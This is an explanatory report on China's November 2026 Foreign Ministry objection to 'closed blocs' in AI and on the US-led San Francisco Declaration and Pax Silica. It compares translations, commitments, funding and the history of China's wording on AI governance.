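# China's November 2026 appeal against closed blocs in AI development

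## What did Mao Ning say, and what was she asked?

On 16 November 2026, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, told reporters in Beijing that artificial intelligence (AI) is an asset shared by all humanity, and that countries should not divide over it along ideological lines or form exclusive groups. The United States and nine partner countries had just signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to work together to protect AI technologies, supply chains and infrastructure. A few days later, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen.

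The ten signatories all take part in Pax Silica, a US initiative begun in December 2025 to secure the supply chains AI depends on. Chinese officials often call such groups *xiao quanzi*, or "small circles". A more neutral English term is "closed bloc", meaning a group of states that shares AI technology, supplies or rules among its members and keeps others out. Mao implied that the ten countries form such a bloc, which is debatable, but she did not argue for it.

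### The exchange

A Bloomberg reporter asked the question at the end of a briefing that had dealt mostly with Middle East diplomacy, a three-way summit and Japan's wartime crimes. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026), the reporter asked whether the agreement would affect the coming meeting of the Chinese and US presidents, and whether China would bring it up there. Mao answered in three sentences. The table shows her Chinese words, as Zeng (曾, 2026) reported them for the state agency China News Service in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, alongside a literal translation and the ministry's English version.

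| Part of the reply | Chinese | Literal sense | Ministry's English |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | 全人类的共同财富 | common wealth of all humanity | "a shared asset of humanity" |
| Ideology | 以意识形态划线 | drawing lines by ideology | "drawing lines along ideological differences" |
| Groups | 封闭排他的小圈子 | closed, exclusive small circles | "exclusive groupings" |
| Joint work | 携手促进人工智能的发展和治理 | joining hands to advance AI's development and governance | "work together for the development and governance of AI" |
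| Purpose | 共同福祉 | common well-being | "common welfare" |
| The presidents' meeting | 双方保持着沟通 | the two sides are keeping in contact | "the two sides are in communication" |

*Caifu*, the noun in the first row, is the everyday word for wealth, so "common wealth" would be as faithful as "shared asset". The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily used "common asset" when it paraphrased Mao Ning on 24 November in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*. The choice makes little difference, since the phrase is political and gives AI no legal status in any translation.

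The English version also has more important omissions. Mao's Chinese sentence opens with *yiguan* ("consistently"), which presents the view as one China has long held. The English has only "China believes", so someone who reads it alone could think the position was new. Mao also limited her objection about ideology to "this field", meaning AI. Without those words, the English sounds like a complaint about ideological groupings in general. The English also omits "closed" and the image of the small circle.

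The Chinese reports agree closely on the reply but much less on the question. Zeng's version includes only the first half of the question, about the effect on the presidents' meeting. The state broadcaster CCTV's version, which the business outlet Yicai (第一财经) carried in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), calls the text a declaration where the ministry has "agreement", and ends the appeal with AI serving all humanity, not its common welfare. In Beijing Daily's (北京日报) *外交部：人工智能是全人类的共同财富，不应当搞封闭排他的“小圈子”* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter says that the signatories mean to guard against so-called "Chinese influence", a claim absent from the official English. It is unclear whether the ministry trimmed the question or the newspaper added to it, but the official version reads as a query about supply chains and the newspaper's as one about containing China.

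### What the reply left out

Mao named neither the United States nor the declaration, and she announced no countermeasure. Asked whether the agreement would affect the presidents' meeting, or whether Xi would raise it, she said only that the two sides were in touch. Earlier in the briefing, a reporter from the Japanese broadcaster NHK had asked about two-way meetings on the margins of that week's summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies, and Mao had no information to share. Zeng (曾, 2026) reported in *外交部介绍中俄美元首会晤相关安排* that the ministry had that day announced a three-way meeting of Xi, Trump and President Vladimir Putin of Russia, to be held in Shenzhen on 19 November.

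The approaching summit probably doesn't fully explain her mildness, since she criticised the United States at briefings that same week. On 12 November, a BBC reporter asked about a spying affair connected with the American chip designer Nvidia, and Mao replied that the United States should stop "fabricating" stories of Chinese spies as a pretext for technology restrictions (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026). The next day, according to Meng (孟, 2026), in *外媒称英伟达芯片出现在上海数据中心，外交部回应*, Bloomberg asked her about American moves to stop Chinese companies from obtaining US computing power abroad. She objected to the abuse of export controls, the government rules that forbid supplying listed goods, software or services to foreign users, or require a licence to do so. But she then turned to what both presidents had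 agreed and to keeping trade relations stable.

On 17 November, with the summit closer still, her colleague Guo Jiakun was far blunter. A reporter asked about a new American rule on access to advanced chips, and Guo, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026), accused the United States of "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said that China "will do what is necessary" to protect its rights. (Guo did not specify any measure.)

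So the ministry was willing to name the United States that week. Its answers more likely differed because a licensing rule harms identifiable Chinese companies, while the declaration by ten governments had not yet done so. A sharper answer to the declaration would also have criticized nine other countries along with the United States. This is an inference from the pattern of the answers, as Mao gave no reason.

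### What a spokesperson's answer is evidence of

An answer at a regular briefing is good evidence of the position the Chinese government wants the world to hear that day, because spokespeople speak for the ministry. The ministry publishes the exchange, and its embassies repost it. The English text of 16 November is on the website of the embassy in Sierra Leone.

Mao's "should not" is a statement, not a law, so it does not bind anyone, including China, or change any existing rules. In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, the State Council (the cabinet) issues regulations, and the Ministry of Commerce announces most export restrictions.

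The position Mao stated on 16 November was already Chinese policy. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) reports that she said on 5 June that major countries should not own AI and that rivalry should not dominate it. On 8 September, Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value* (2026) covered the opening of a training workshop in Beijing, where Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin warned against letting individual countries "and a handful of enterprises" monopolise AI resources. Because the position is public, other governments can hold China to it as readily as China holds them to it.

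### What the dispute is about

The Bloomberg reporter asked about the AI supply chain, but Mao spoke about AI in general. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing roughly what that chain includes.

The AI supply chain is everything needed to build and run AI, from minerals, chips and chipmaking tools to energy, data centres and software. Its scarcest product is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes from very large numbers of advanced chips working together. A company can rent compute from a data centre in another country instead of owning the chips, which is why the rule that Guo attacked has "remote access" in its title. According to the reporter who asked about the rule, exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, where the risk that the chips end up serving China is higher than normal.

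Export controls work only when buyers have few other suppliers, as with advanced chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips used for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, printing their circuits onto silicon with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Much of the specialised memory comes from South Korea. A leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years of know-how to run well, so few companies try and late entrants struggle. Similarly, only a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, have the compute, money and experienced staff to train advanced models.

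Open-weight models weaken this control somewhat. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, run and adapt the model. No government can easily recall a model once it is published. A closed bloc therefore has much more leverage over chips than over published models, though running a large model still takes computing power.

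### How a state newspaper enlarged the objection

Mao objected on principle. On 24 November, Science and Technology Daily built on her objection with claims about cost, effectiveness and legitimacy that she had not made. It also named the United States and the declaration, neither of which she had named.

Their central argument is that AI development depends on many countries. Algorithms improve through open-source work by developers everywhere, hardware comes from factories in several countries, and commercial uses need varied markets. They imagine a mature AI system that combines North American algorithms, East Asian manufacturing, European expertise in governance and uses found in emerging markets. They argue that market forces produced this division of labour and that politicians cannot easily undo it. In their view, forcing China out would raise costs, slow development and deprive other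 countries' companies of a large market. They cite Shattered, a technology news outlet, on costs.

They also argue that exclusion fails to achieve its own aims. They cite a June Associated Press report that American export controls had helped China's chipmakers grow faster and weakened Nvidia's position in China. They also quote the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, which in January described Pax Silica as a statement of principles "still without an implementation mechanism".

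In the rest of the commentary, the reporters argue that participation in AI governance should not be a privilege that a few countries hand out. They cite a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which found that many middle powers were joining every initiative and declining to pick a side. They also write that technological strength brings a duty to provide open and predictable public goods.

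A day later, Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli shortened the argument to a few lines beside a video, in Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*. They dropped the citations and used harsher language, describing the signatories as "blockading the AI supply chain" and their pact as "a shackle on development".

These arguments are hard to reconcile. A pact too weak to affect a globalised industry can hardly blockade it. The Elcano description is ten months older than the declaration and concerns Pax Silica at its start, so it isn't evidence that the new text lacks a mechanism. If American controls have made Chinese chipmakers stronger, they look more like an American mistake than a harm to China.

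Interdependence through a handful of companies in a few places makes production efficient, but it also makes governments afraid of losing access. The staff reporters partly concede this when they write that China will not "surrender control over critical technologies and capabilities to others", an aim the ten signatories could adopt unchanged. The point about cost is the soundest, since a buyer who rules out suppliers will usually pay more. But the reporters don't estimate the extra cost, and the signatories may well think it worth paying.

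A newspaper commentary also carries less authority than a spokesperson's answer, even when the state owns the newspaper. It is a fair guide to how the official press expands on an official position, but it doesn't commit the Foreign Ministry to any of the claims it adds.

### Chronology, December 2025 to November 2026

- December 2025: The United States begins Pax Silica.
- 12 December 2025: China announces that Shenzhen will host the APEC leaders' meeting in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *2026 APEC meeting to be held on Nov. 18-19 in China's Shenzhen* (2025).
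- 5 June 2026: Mao Ning says that major countries should not own AI, and looks ahead to a July conference on AI governance in Shanghai.
- 8 September 2026: Mao says that China has established the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body; officials from 37 countries are attending the workshop in Beijing.
- 16 October 2026: The US Commerce Department releases its rule on remote access to advanced chips.
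- November 2026: The United States and nine Pax Silica partners sign the San Francisco Declaration.
- 16 November 2026: Mao calls AI a shared asset of humanity and objects to exclusive groups.
- 17 November 2026: Guo Jiakun, answering a question about the American chip rule, accuses the United States of economic coercion.
- 18 and 19 November 2026: APEC leaders gather in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi meet.
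- 24 and 25 November 2026: Science and Technology Daily publishes its two attacks on the declaration.

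## What did the United States and nine partners sign?

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which the Bloomberg reporter raised in Beijing the next day. They agreed to treat protecting AI technologies, supply chains and infrastructure as a shared task, and they proposed five working groups to carry it out. The declaration does not name China. As far as published accounts show, it creates no legal duties or new export controls.

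Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, convened the signing of the San Francisco Declaration at the Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI on the State Department's press release. A State Department photograph caption in Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the same ten countries.

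The United States signed with nine partners. A count of eight has also circulated, probably because early coverage gave a partial list. Park (박, 2026), citing the Financial Times in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, named eight partners and left out Singapore, but the list ended with "and others".

According to Park, Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, still lists only ten signatories, but its dateline is 17 November, so it may have missed later signatures.

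The group is weaker without the Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC. The ten governments want to guard the AI supply chain, and those two companies are its hardest suppliers to replace.

### What the signatories want to protect

According to ANI's report, the declaration covers two kinds of asset. The first is sensitive technologies, which include the goods, software, materials, components, production inputs, manufacturing capabilities and knowledge that the supply chain needs. A technology counts as sensitive if hostile actors who stole it, bought it or received it illegally could gain a significant military or intelligence advantage, acquire undue economic leverage, or endanger national or economic security.

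That test is wide because it covers knowledge as well as equipment. Customs officers can stop a lithography machine at a port, but knowledge also leaves with engineers, in files and through ordinary business deals, so protecting it would probably mean screening investments and research partnerships as well as exports. "Economic leverage" is wider still, because almost any product with few suppliers gives some leverage to whoever controls it. A government could apply the test to refined minerals as easily as to the best chips.

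The other kind of asset is critical infrastructure: ports, terminals, transport networks, communications and logistics systems, energy networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories want to prevent disruption, degradation and hostile control of these systems, and unauthorised exposure of the data that passes through them. Shipping records, for example, can show who is buying which chips, in what quantity and by what route.

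The signatories also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" by finding more suppliers, and more trusted ones. They list economic coercion, supply disruptions and "non-market" practices as problems to address. In trade diplomacy, "non-market" usually refers to heavy state subsidies and selling abroad below cost.

The declaration relies on each country's existing laws for protection. The ten governments call for stronger enforcement of national policies against "undue access, influence or control", which leaves each government to write its own rules. They also promise one another mutually beneficial access to new technologies. The declaration could serve as the basis of a closed bloc, since it offers access to partners and protection against hostile actors, but how closed the bloc became would depend on those national rules.

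### The five working groups

The declaration proposes groups on the following subjects:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of the technology across key parts of the economy
- supply chain cooperation across the whole "technology stack", meaning the layers from minerals and chips up to software
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
- security and resilience

Only the last two are plainly about protection. The first two are more about helping companies build and sell AI, which is closer to industrial policy than to security. The hubs are the vaguest item. They might be modeled on an economic security zone that the United States and Kazakhstan plan to set up together to protect mineral supplies. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that Helberg announced the zone in June,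 but nobody has said that the November hubs will follow it.

The groups would also have to produce any practical effect. The ten governments have adopted a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, but such a framework matters mainly once officials use it to draw up lists. It would protect little if one member restricted a component that another sold freely.

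### Is any of it binding?

The November declaration signed by the United States and nine partners is probably not binding. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the first Pax Silica text as non-binding when Singapore signed it in December 2025, and the November declaration looks similar. The reports mention no penalties, deadlines or procedure for settling disputes, and the working groups are only proposals. Bureaucracy Times also points out that the signatories left open how they would carry out their commitments.

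No report of the declaration mentions a duty to support other signatories, for instance by matching a partner's export ban or helping a partner whose mineral supplies another country has cut off. A defence pact, by comparison, obliges its members to act when another member is attacked. The declaration's closing passage, which Times of Oman quotes, does sound a little like such a pact. In it, the signatories affirm "that the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all".

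The State Department presents the text as an advance on what came before, calling it "a working partnership with a common baseline and a path to act on it". That seems a fair description of the intention. A non-binding text can still change what governments do, because officials who meet regularly in a working group have to report progress to each other, and a government that keeps diverging from the others has to explain why. It is too early to tell whether that has happened with this one.

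### Why does the text refer to "superintelligence"?

ANI describes the supply chains as those of "Super Intelligence (SI)" and says the signatories are preparing for an "SI era". The two earlier Pax Silica texts refer only to AI. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. ANI doesn't define the term, and it is unclear why the State Department adopted it.

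The change in wording probably has little practical effect. AI already needs ports, power networks, chips and software, and Bureaucracy Times describes the subject simply as advanced artificial intelligence. The signatories may have chosen the new word to show how much they think is at stake.

The dangers in the reported text all come from other people: thieves, hostile governments, and trading partners who use supplies as a threat. The text does not seem to reflect concern about superintelligence itself, though people who use the term in discussions of safety often worry that humans could lose control of such a system. Helberg had similarly said in June that American officials took a practical view of AI's dangers and thought of them mainly as threats to infrastructure and cyber security, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

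### How Pax Silica grew

The State Department announced Pax Silica on 11 December 2025 and held its first summit in Washington the next day. Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration there: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Japan had signed a separate statement with the United States on economic cooperation before the meeting, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025).

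The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) gives the full text, which mostly states beliefs and hopes. The seven governments "encourage efforts to partner" on everything from minerals refining to frontier models (the most capable AI models), and they "seek" to build trusted data centres and cables. They want to give trusted partners access to the full range of technologies behind the AI economy. They complain about "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices" without mentioning China, though American and European officials have for years used these phrases mostly about Chinese industry.

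In one sentence near the end of the December text, the signatories say they understand the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "from undue access, influence, or control". Eleven months later, in November, ten governments built a whole declaration around that idea and used nearly the same words. They also added references to hostile actors and economic coercion, which are not in the December text.

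Qatar and the UAE became the eighth and ninth signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Those nine and India make up the ten that signed in San Francisco. The largest expansion came with the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. The European Union joined through its executive arm, the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Ten new countries joined that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

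By August the Pax Silica Declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. So well over half of the governments and bodies in Pax Silica were not among the first to sign the San Francisco Declaration.

At the June summit, 35 countries and regions also signed a third text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). Signing the statement did not make a government a signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration, so the two totals differ.

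In the June *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "support" policies that advance innovation and "aim to champion" a pro-growth regulatory environment. This wording is softer than MLex's summary, which described the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The signatories also plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, hope to ease cross-border investment, and want to expand access to compute. They favour both open and closed models, and they will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries.

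| | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity statement | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 December 2025 | June 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | 35 | 10 |
| Main aim | Reliable supply chains among trusted partners | Investment, innovation and wider use of AI | Protection of technologies and infrastructure |
| Main commitments | Coordinate on investment security, reduce dependencies, address unfair trade | Support light regulation, joint research and cross-border investment | Use a common framework for sensitive assets, enforce national rules more strongly, form working groups |
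| Complaints about outsiders | Overcapacity, dumping, non-market practices | None | Hostile actors, economic coercion, non-market practices |

The June statement has the most signatories and the lightest commitments. It mostly promises investment and cooperation, so a government can sign it and lose nothing. The San Francisco Declaration, which has the fewest signatories so far, calls on governments to enforce restrictions that could cost their companies sales and annoy a large trading partner. This comparison is a little unfair to the declaration, since it was new in November and more countries were expected to join. Still, far more governments seem interested in American AI and investment than willing to police technology alongside the United States.

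### How much money is behind it?

A $250 million fund and a $50 million cargo project in Panama often come up in connection with the declaration. Both predate it, and neither is a joint pledge by the ten signatories.

The State Department announced on 26 March that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. It said it would work with Congress to allocate the money. Bureaucracy Times reviewed the public records but could not establish how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

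The fund would also be small for the industry, covering one percent of the cost of a single leading chip factory, at $25 billion. The money makes more sense as a way to attract other investors, and the department said it hoped for private and sovereign-wealth money. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* mentions proposed investment through SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE, and argues that the fund needs a few early successes to be credible.

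The Panama figure is better documented. In June, according to Jewish Insider, Helberg announced a service for partners who ship valuable AI goods through Panama, an application called PaxPass to speed up those shipments, and $50 million in American funding for the platform. On 12 August the State Department invited bids for what appears to be the same project, now called Silicon Highway. Bureaucracy Times found that the department's listing allowed up to three awards of up to $50 million each. Applications closed on 20 August, only eight days after the department invited bids.

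The same listing gives the estimated total funding as $0. This may be a clerical matter and doesn't show that the money was missing, but it means the official record does not yet confirm a $50 million budget. The department told applicants that the $50 million would cover both the Panama pilot and a possible expansion to other countries. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won an award or that work had begun.

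The project is an example of what protecting a supply chain might involve. The platform would verify shipments cryptographically so that officials could detect altered records. It would then compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use AI to estimate which shipments were risky, and let qualifying cargo through faster. Customs officers would still make decisions under national law.

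A system like this could catch chips on their way to a forbidden buyer. It could also harm honest shippers that the software wrongly marked as risky, and Bureaucracy Times asks how such companies would get errors corrected. The platform also fits awkwardly with the declaration, because the signatories are worried about exposure of logistics data and the platform would gather a great deal of it in one place.

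In explanatory material for fiscal year 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee calls for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica. This request is weaker than an enacted requirement, though, and a general strategy might include little about who receives money.

### What American officials say it is for

The State Department says Pax Silica's purpose is economic security. In December 2025 a spokesperson described it as an effort to build a "secure, prosperous, and innovation driven silicon supply chain", according to Adnkronos' *U.S. to Form Supply Chain Coalition with Japan, Others* (2025). In November the department added that no country could secure the foundations of the coming era alone. This is true at least of the chip industry, where even the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

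Helberg gave a more pointed reason at the launch. According to Adnkronos, which carried a report by the Japanese agency Jiji Press, he said that aligning the partners' approaches to economic security would give them the cohesion to block the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad. This is the clearest evidence that Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, saw it from the start as a way to counter China, but the other governments did not put that aim into the text they signed.

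American officials have also openly said they want to stay ahead. In June a State Department representative, commenting on restrictions that involved the American AI company Anthropic, told The National that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding". Partners might reasonably prefer a supply chain in which nobody dominates, but they may accept American dominance if it comes with access to American chips and models, which the December text promises to try to provide.

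By November, Helberg's public explanation was closer to the language of the declaration. Park reports that he called it historic because the partners had agreed to treat the security of these technologies and the infrastructure behind them as a joint responsibility. That explanation did not name China, but press reports continued to do so. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) placed the signing "amid competition with China", and Park read it as an attempt to check China's influence over AI supply chains at a time when China controls rare earths and other materials that advanced industries need.

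## Where does China's wording come from, and what does it commit China to?

Most of Mao Ning's November reply repeated the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China published in October 2023. In it, China objected to ideological lines and exclusive groups. The description of AI as a common asset is newer, though Chinese diplomats were using it by May 2025. None of this wording obliges China to share models, chips or income with other countries. China has also promised training and other aid, in amounts it sets itself.

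Chinese commentators also treated the position as old. Zhang Mengran wrote in the Chinese edition of Science and Technology Daily on 24 November that the ministry had "reiterated" (*chongshen*) it.

### The Initiative of October 2023

The Initiative has a short preamble and eleven proposals. China (2025) sent the Chinese and English texts to a United Nations commission on science and technology, along with three later policy documents.

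Many of the proposals could appear in any country's AI policy. China wants AI to serve people, respect privacy and stay under human control, and it wants developers to avoid bias and make their systems easier to explain. It says governments should test AI systems and manage them by level of risk, and major countries should be especially careful with military uses. In its view, companies that supply AI abroad should obey local law, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's affairs. China also wants developing countries to have a larger voice, and it supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

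The November reply draws on the Initiative's fourth proposal, which concerns equality. In it, China says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. It calls for shared knowledge and open-source technology, then lists what it opposes. The table compares that list, and a few phrases from elsewhere in the Initiative, with the Chinese Foreign Ministry transcript of Mao's reply.

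| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Mao, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | "a new area of human development" | "a shared asset of humanity" |
| Ideology | opposes "drawing ideological lines" | "no drawing lines along ideological differences" |
| Groups | opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries" | no "forming exclusive groupings" |
| Supply chain | opposes "disrupting the global AI supply chain" through monopolies and coercion | nothing |
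| Joint work | governance is "a common task" | all should "work together" on development and governance |
| Purpose | "increasing the wellbeing of humanity" | "the common welfare of humanity" |

Both Chinese texts use the same seven characters to describe drawing lines by ideology, although the two English versions word it differently.

But the objection to groups became broader. In 2023 China opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and the Chinese text includes the word *eyi*, "maliciously", which the English omits. Mao's objection to closed groups had no such condition. The San Francisco signatories could answer the 2023 version by saying that they only mean to protect their own technology, but that wouldn't answer Mao's. The broader wording is weak evidence of a change in policy, since a spokesperson answering in three sentences will drop qualifications.

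The empty cell in the table is more surprising, because Bloomberg had asked about a supply chain agreement and China already had a sentence about supply chains. But that sentence accuses somebody of monopoly and coercion, so Mao may have left it out for the same reason she didn't name the United States.

### How the wording developed in 2025 and 2026

On 12 May 2025, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu opened a training workshop at Tsinghua University in Beijing for participants from nearly 40 countries and regional organisations. In *Developing AI for Good and for All*, Ma (2025) called AI "a common asset of mankind, not a game reserved for the wealthy nations". He was contrasting rich and poor countries, and did not mention ideological lines or exclusive groups. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025), Sun Xiaobo, the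 ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, made the same contrast at the next workshop in October and described AI as the crystallised wisdom of all humanity.

By the summer of 2026, reporters were asking about rivalry, and the answers changed accordingly. *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026) includes the question that prompted Mao's remark of 5 June. The reporter said that some Western media had described the AI race as a contest between China and the United States that could deepen confrontation between blocs, and that Chinese and American companies had recently begun several joint projects.

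Xinhua, the state news agency, published two English versions of Mao's answer. In *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026), she says that major countries should not own AI. In *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), AI is "not the exclusive domain of major countries". Only "owned" suggests a claim about property, so the English versions are poor evidence that Mao meant anything about ownership.

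On 16 July, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, CCTV asked another spokesperson, Lin Jian, a more hostile question. It concerned claims that China was using the conference to win over poorer countries and gain dominance in AI, and The Economist's description of Chinese open-source AI as a trap. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026), Lin said that China opposed ideological lines and "conducting technological blockade". He used "blockade" in place of the Initiative's longer sentence about supply chains and did not mention exclusive groups.

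### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping opened the conference on 17 July. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, offered four "observations":

- Countries should encourage open source, collaboration and sharing, so that every industry can benefit from AI.
- AI must stay secure and under human control, with laws, monitoring and emergency plans to prevent abuse.
- AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the distinctiveness of national cultures.
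- Countries should build a widely accepted system of governance, with an important role for the UN, and help poorer countries catch up.

Xi didn't mention ideological lines or exclusive groups. He came closest when discussing security, where he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. This criticism covers more than the older one. A government can deny that its partnerships have anything to do with ideology, but American officials could hardly deny that their chip controls are about national security, because that is how they defend them.

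He also said more about safety than Chinese leaders usually had. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that Xi made his first known reference to loss of control as a danger specific to AI. She is not sure that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. Chinese officials also use "control" to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology.

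The official English again translates Xi's description of AI loosely, as "an invaluable asset that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". In the bilingual text, he calls it 全人类共同的智慧结晶和宝贵财富, roughly "the crystallised wisdom and precious wealth common to all humanity". "Common to all humanity" applies to the wealth as well as the wisdom, and the word for wealth, *caifu*, is the one Mao used in November. When Mao called the asset shared, she was condensing what Xi had said four months earlier, though the English could suggest that she went beyond him.

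The phrase also suggests that AI might belong to everyone because people everywhere contributed to it. Xi began by recalling the 1956 American workshop where young scholars proposed the idea of artificial intelligence, and the researchers around the world who developed it over the next 70 years. This shared work is a reasonable basis for a moral claim, but a much weaker one for a claim to the chips in a particular data centre, which somebody has paid for.

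Sun Xiaobo repeated the line about an invaluable asset at a meeting with UN officials in Xi'an on 21 August. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) also returned to supply chains, asking that they remain stable and that countries "break resource bottlenecks". He warned against letting a few countries or companies monopolise AI resources.

From 2023 to 2026, Chinese officials consistently opposed exclusion and called for openness, human control of AI and a larger voice for developing countries. Their terms for exclusion changed, from groups and monopolies to blockades, stretched ideas of security and finally small circles. The larger change was in how they described AI itself. In 2023 they described governing AI as a task that countries shared, and by 2025 they described AI itself as shared.

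### Is AI a common heritage of mankind?

"Common asset" sounds like "common heritage of mankind", a principle that does have legal force. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies it to the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction and the minerals there. No state may claim sovereignty over the area. Rights to the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on its behalf. A company needs a contract with the Authority to mine, and the Authority must provide for the equitable sharing of financial benefits.

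China has proposed nothing like this for AI. Its texts propose no authority to license the use of AI and no formula for dividing the proceeds. The seabed principle keeps states from claiming sovereignty over the resource, whereas in the Initiative China insists that AI suppliers respect each country's sovereignty and accept its jurisdiction. The Chinese terms also differ, with the convention using *gongtong jicheng caichan*, "commonly inherited property", and Mao using *gongtong caifu*, "common wealth". China is a party to the convention, so its diplomats know the legal term and could have used it.

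The history of the seabed rules also suggests that going further would be hard. The 1982 text required mining contractors to make their technology available to the Authority's own mining enterprise on fair commercial terms. Industrial countries objected, though that technology was far less valuable than advanced AI is now, and a 1994 agreement removed the requirement.

### Is it a public good?

Chinese officials also call AI an "international public good". In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can practically keep others from using it. Street lighting is a common example.

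Published research fits well. A thousand laboratories can use the same training method without using it up, and its inventors can't take it back once it's published. Open-weight models come close, since copying one costs almost nothing and copies are hard to recall. But the developer decides whether to publish each new version. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says Chinese companies might stop because the best models are expensive to train, so companies will want revenue from them, and because more powerful models are riskier to publish. She read Xi's speech as a sign that China wasn't ready to give up open source yet.

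A closed model that customers reach over the internet is excludable, because the company can refuse or cancel an account. It is also partly rival, because every answer uses computing time that could have gone to someone else. Chips and compute have neither property of a public good, since a chip in Shanghai can't also run in Nairobi and its owner decides who uses it.

So "public good" describes the knowledge in AI fairly well but the equipment badly, and the dispute over the San Francisco Declaration is largely about equipment.

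The official texts are more cautious than the slogan. The English version of China's July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity", but the Chinese version says that it "can also be" (*ye keyi shi*) one. Ma had likewise urged countries to "truly make" AI such a good, which implies that it wasn't one yet.

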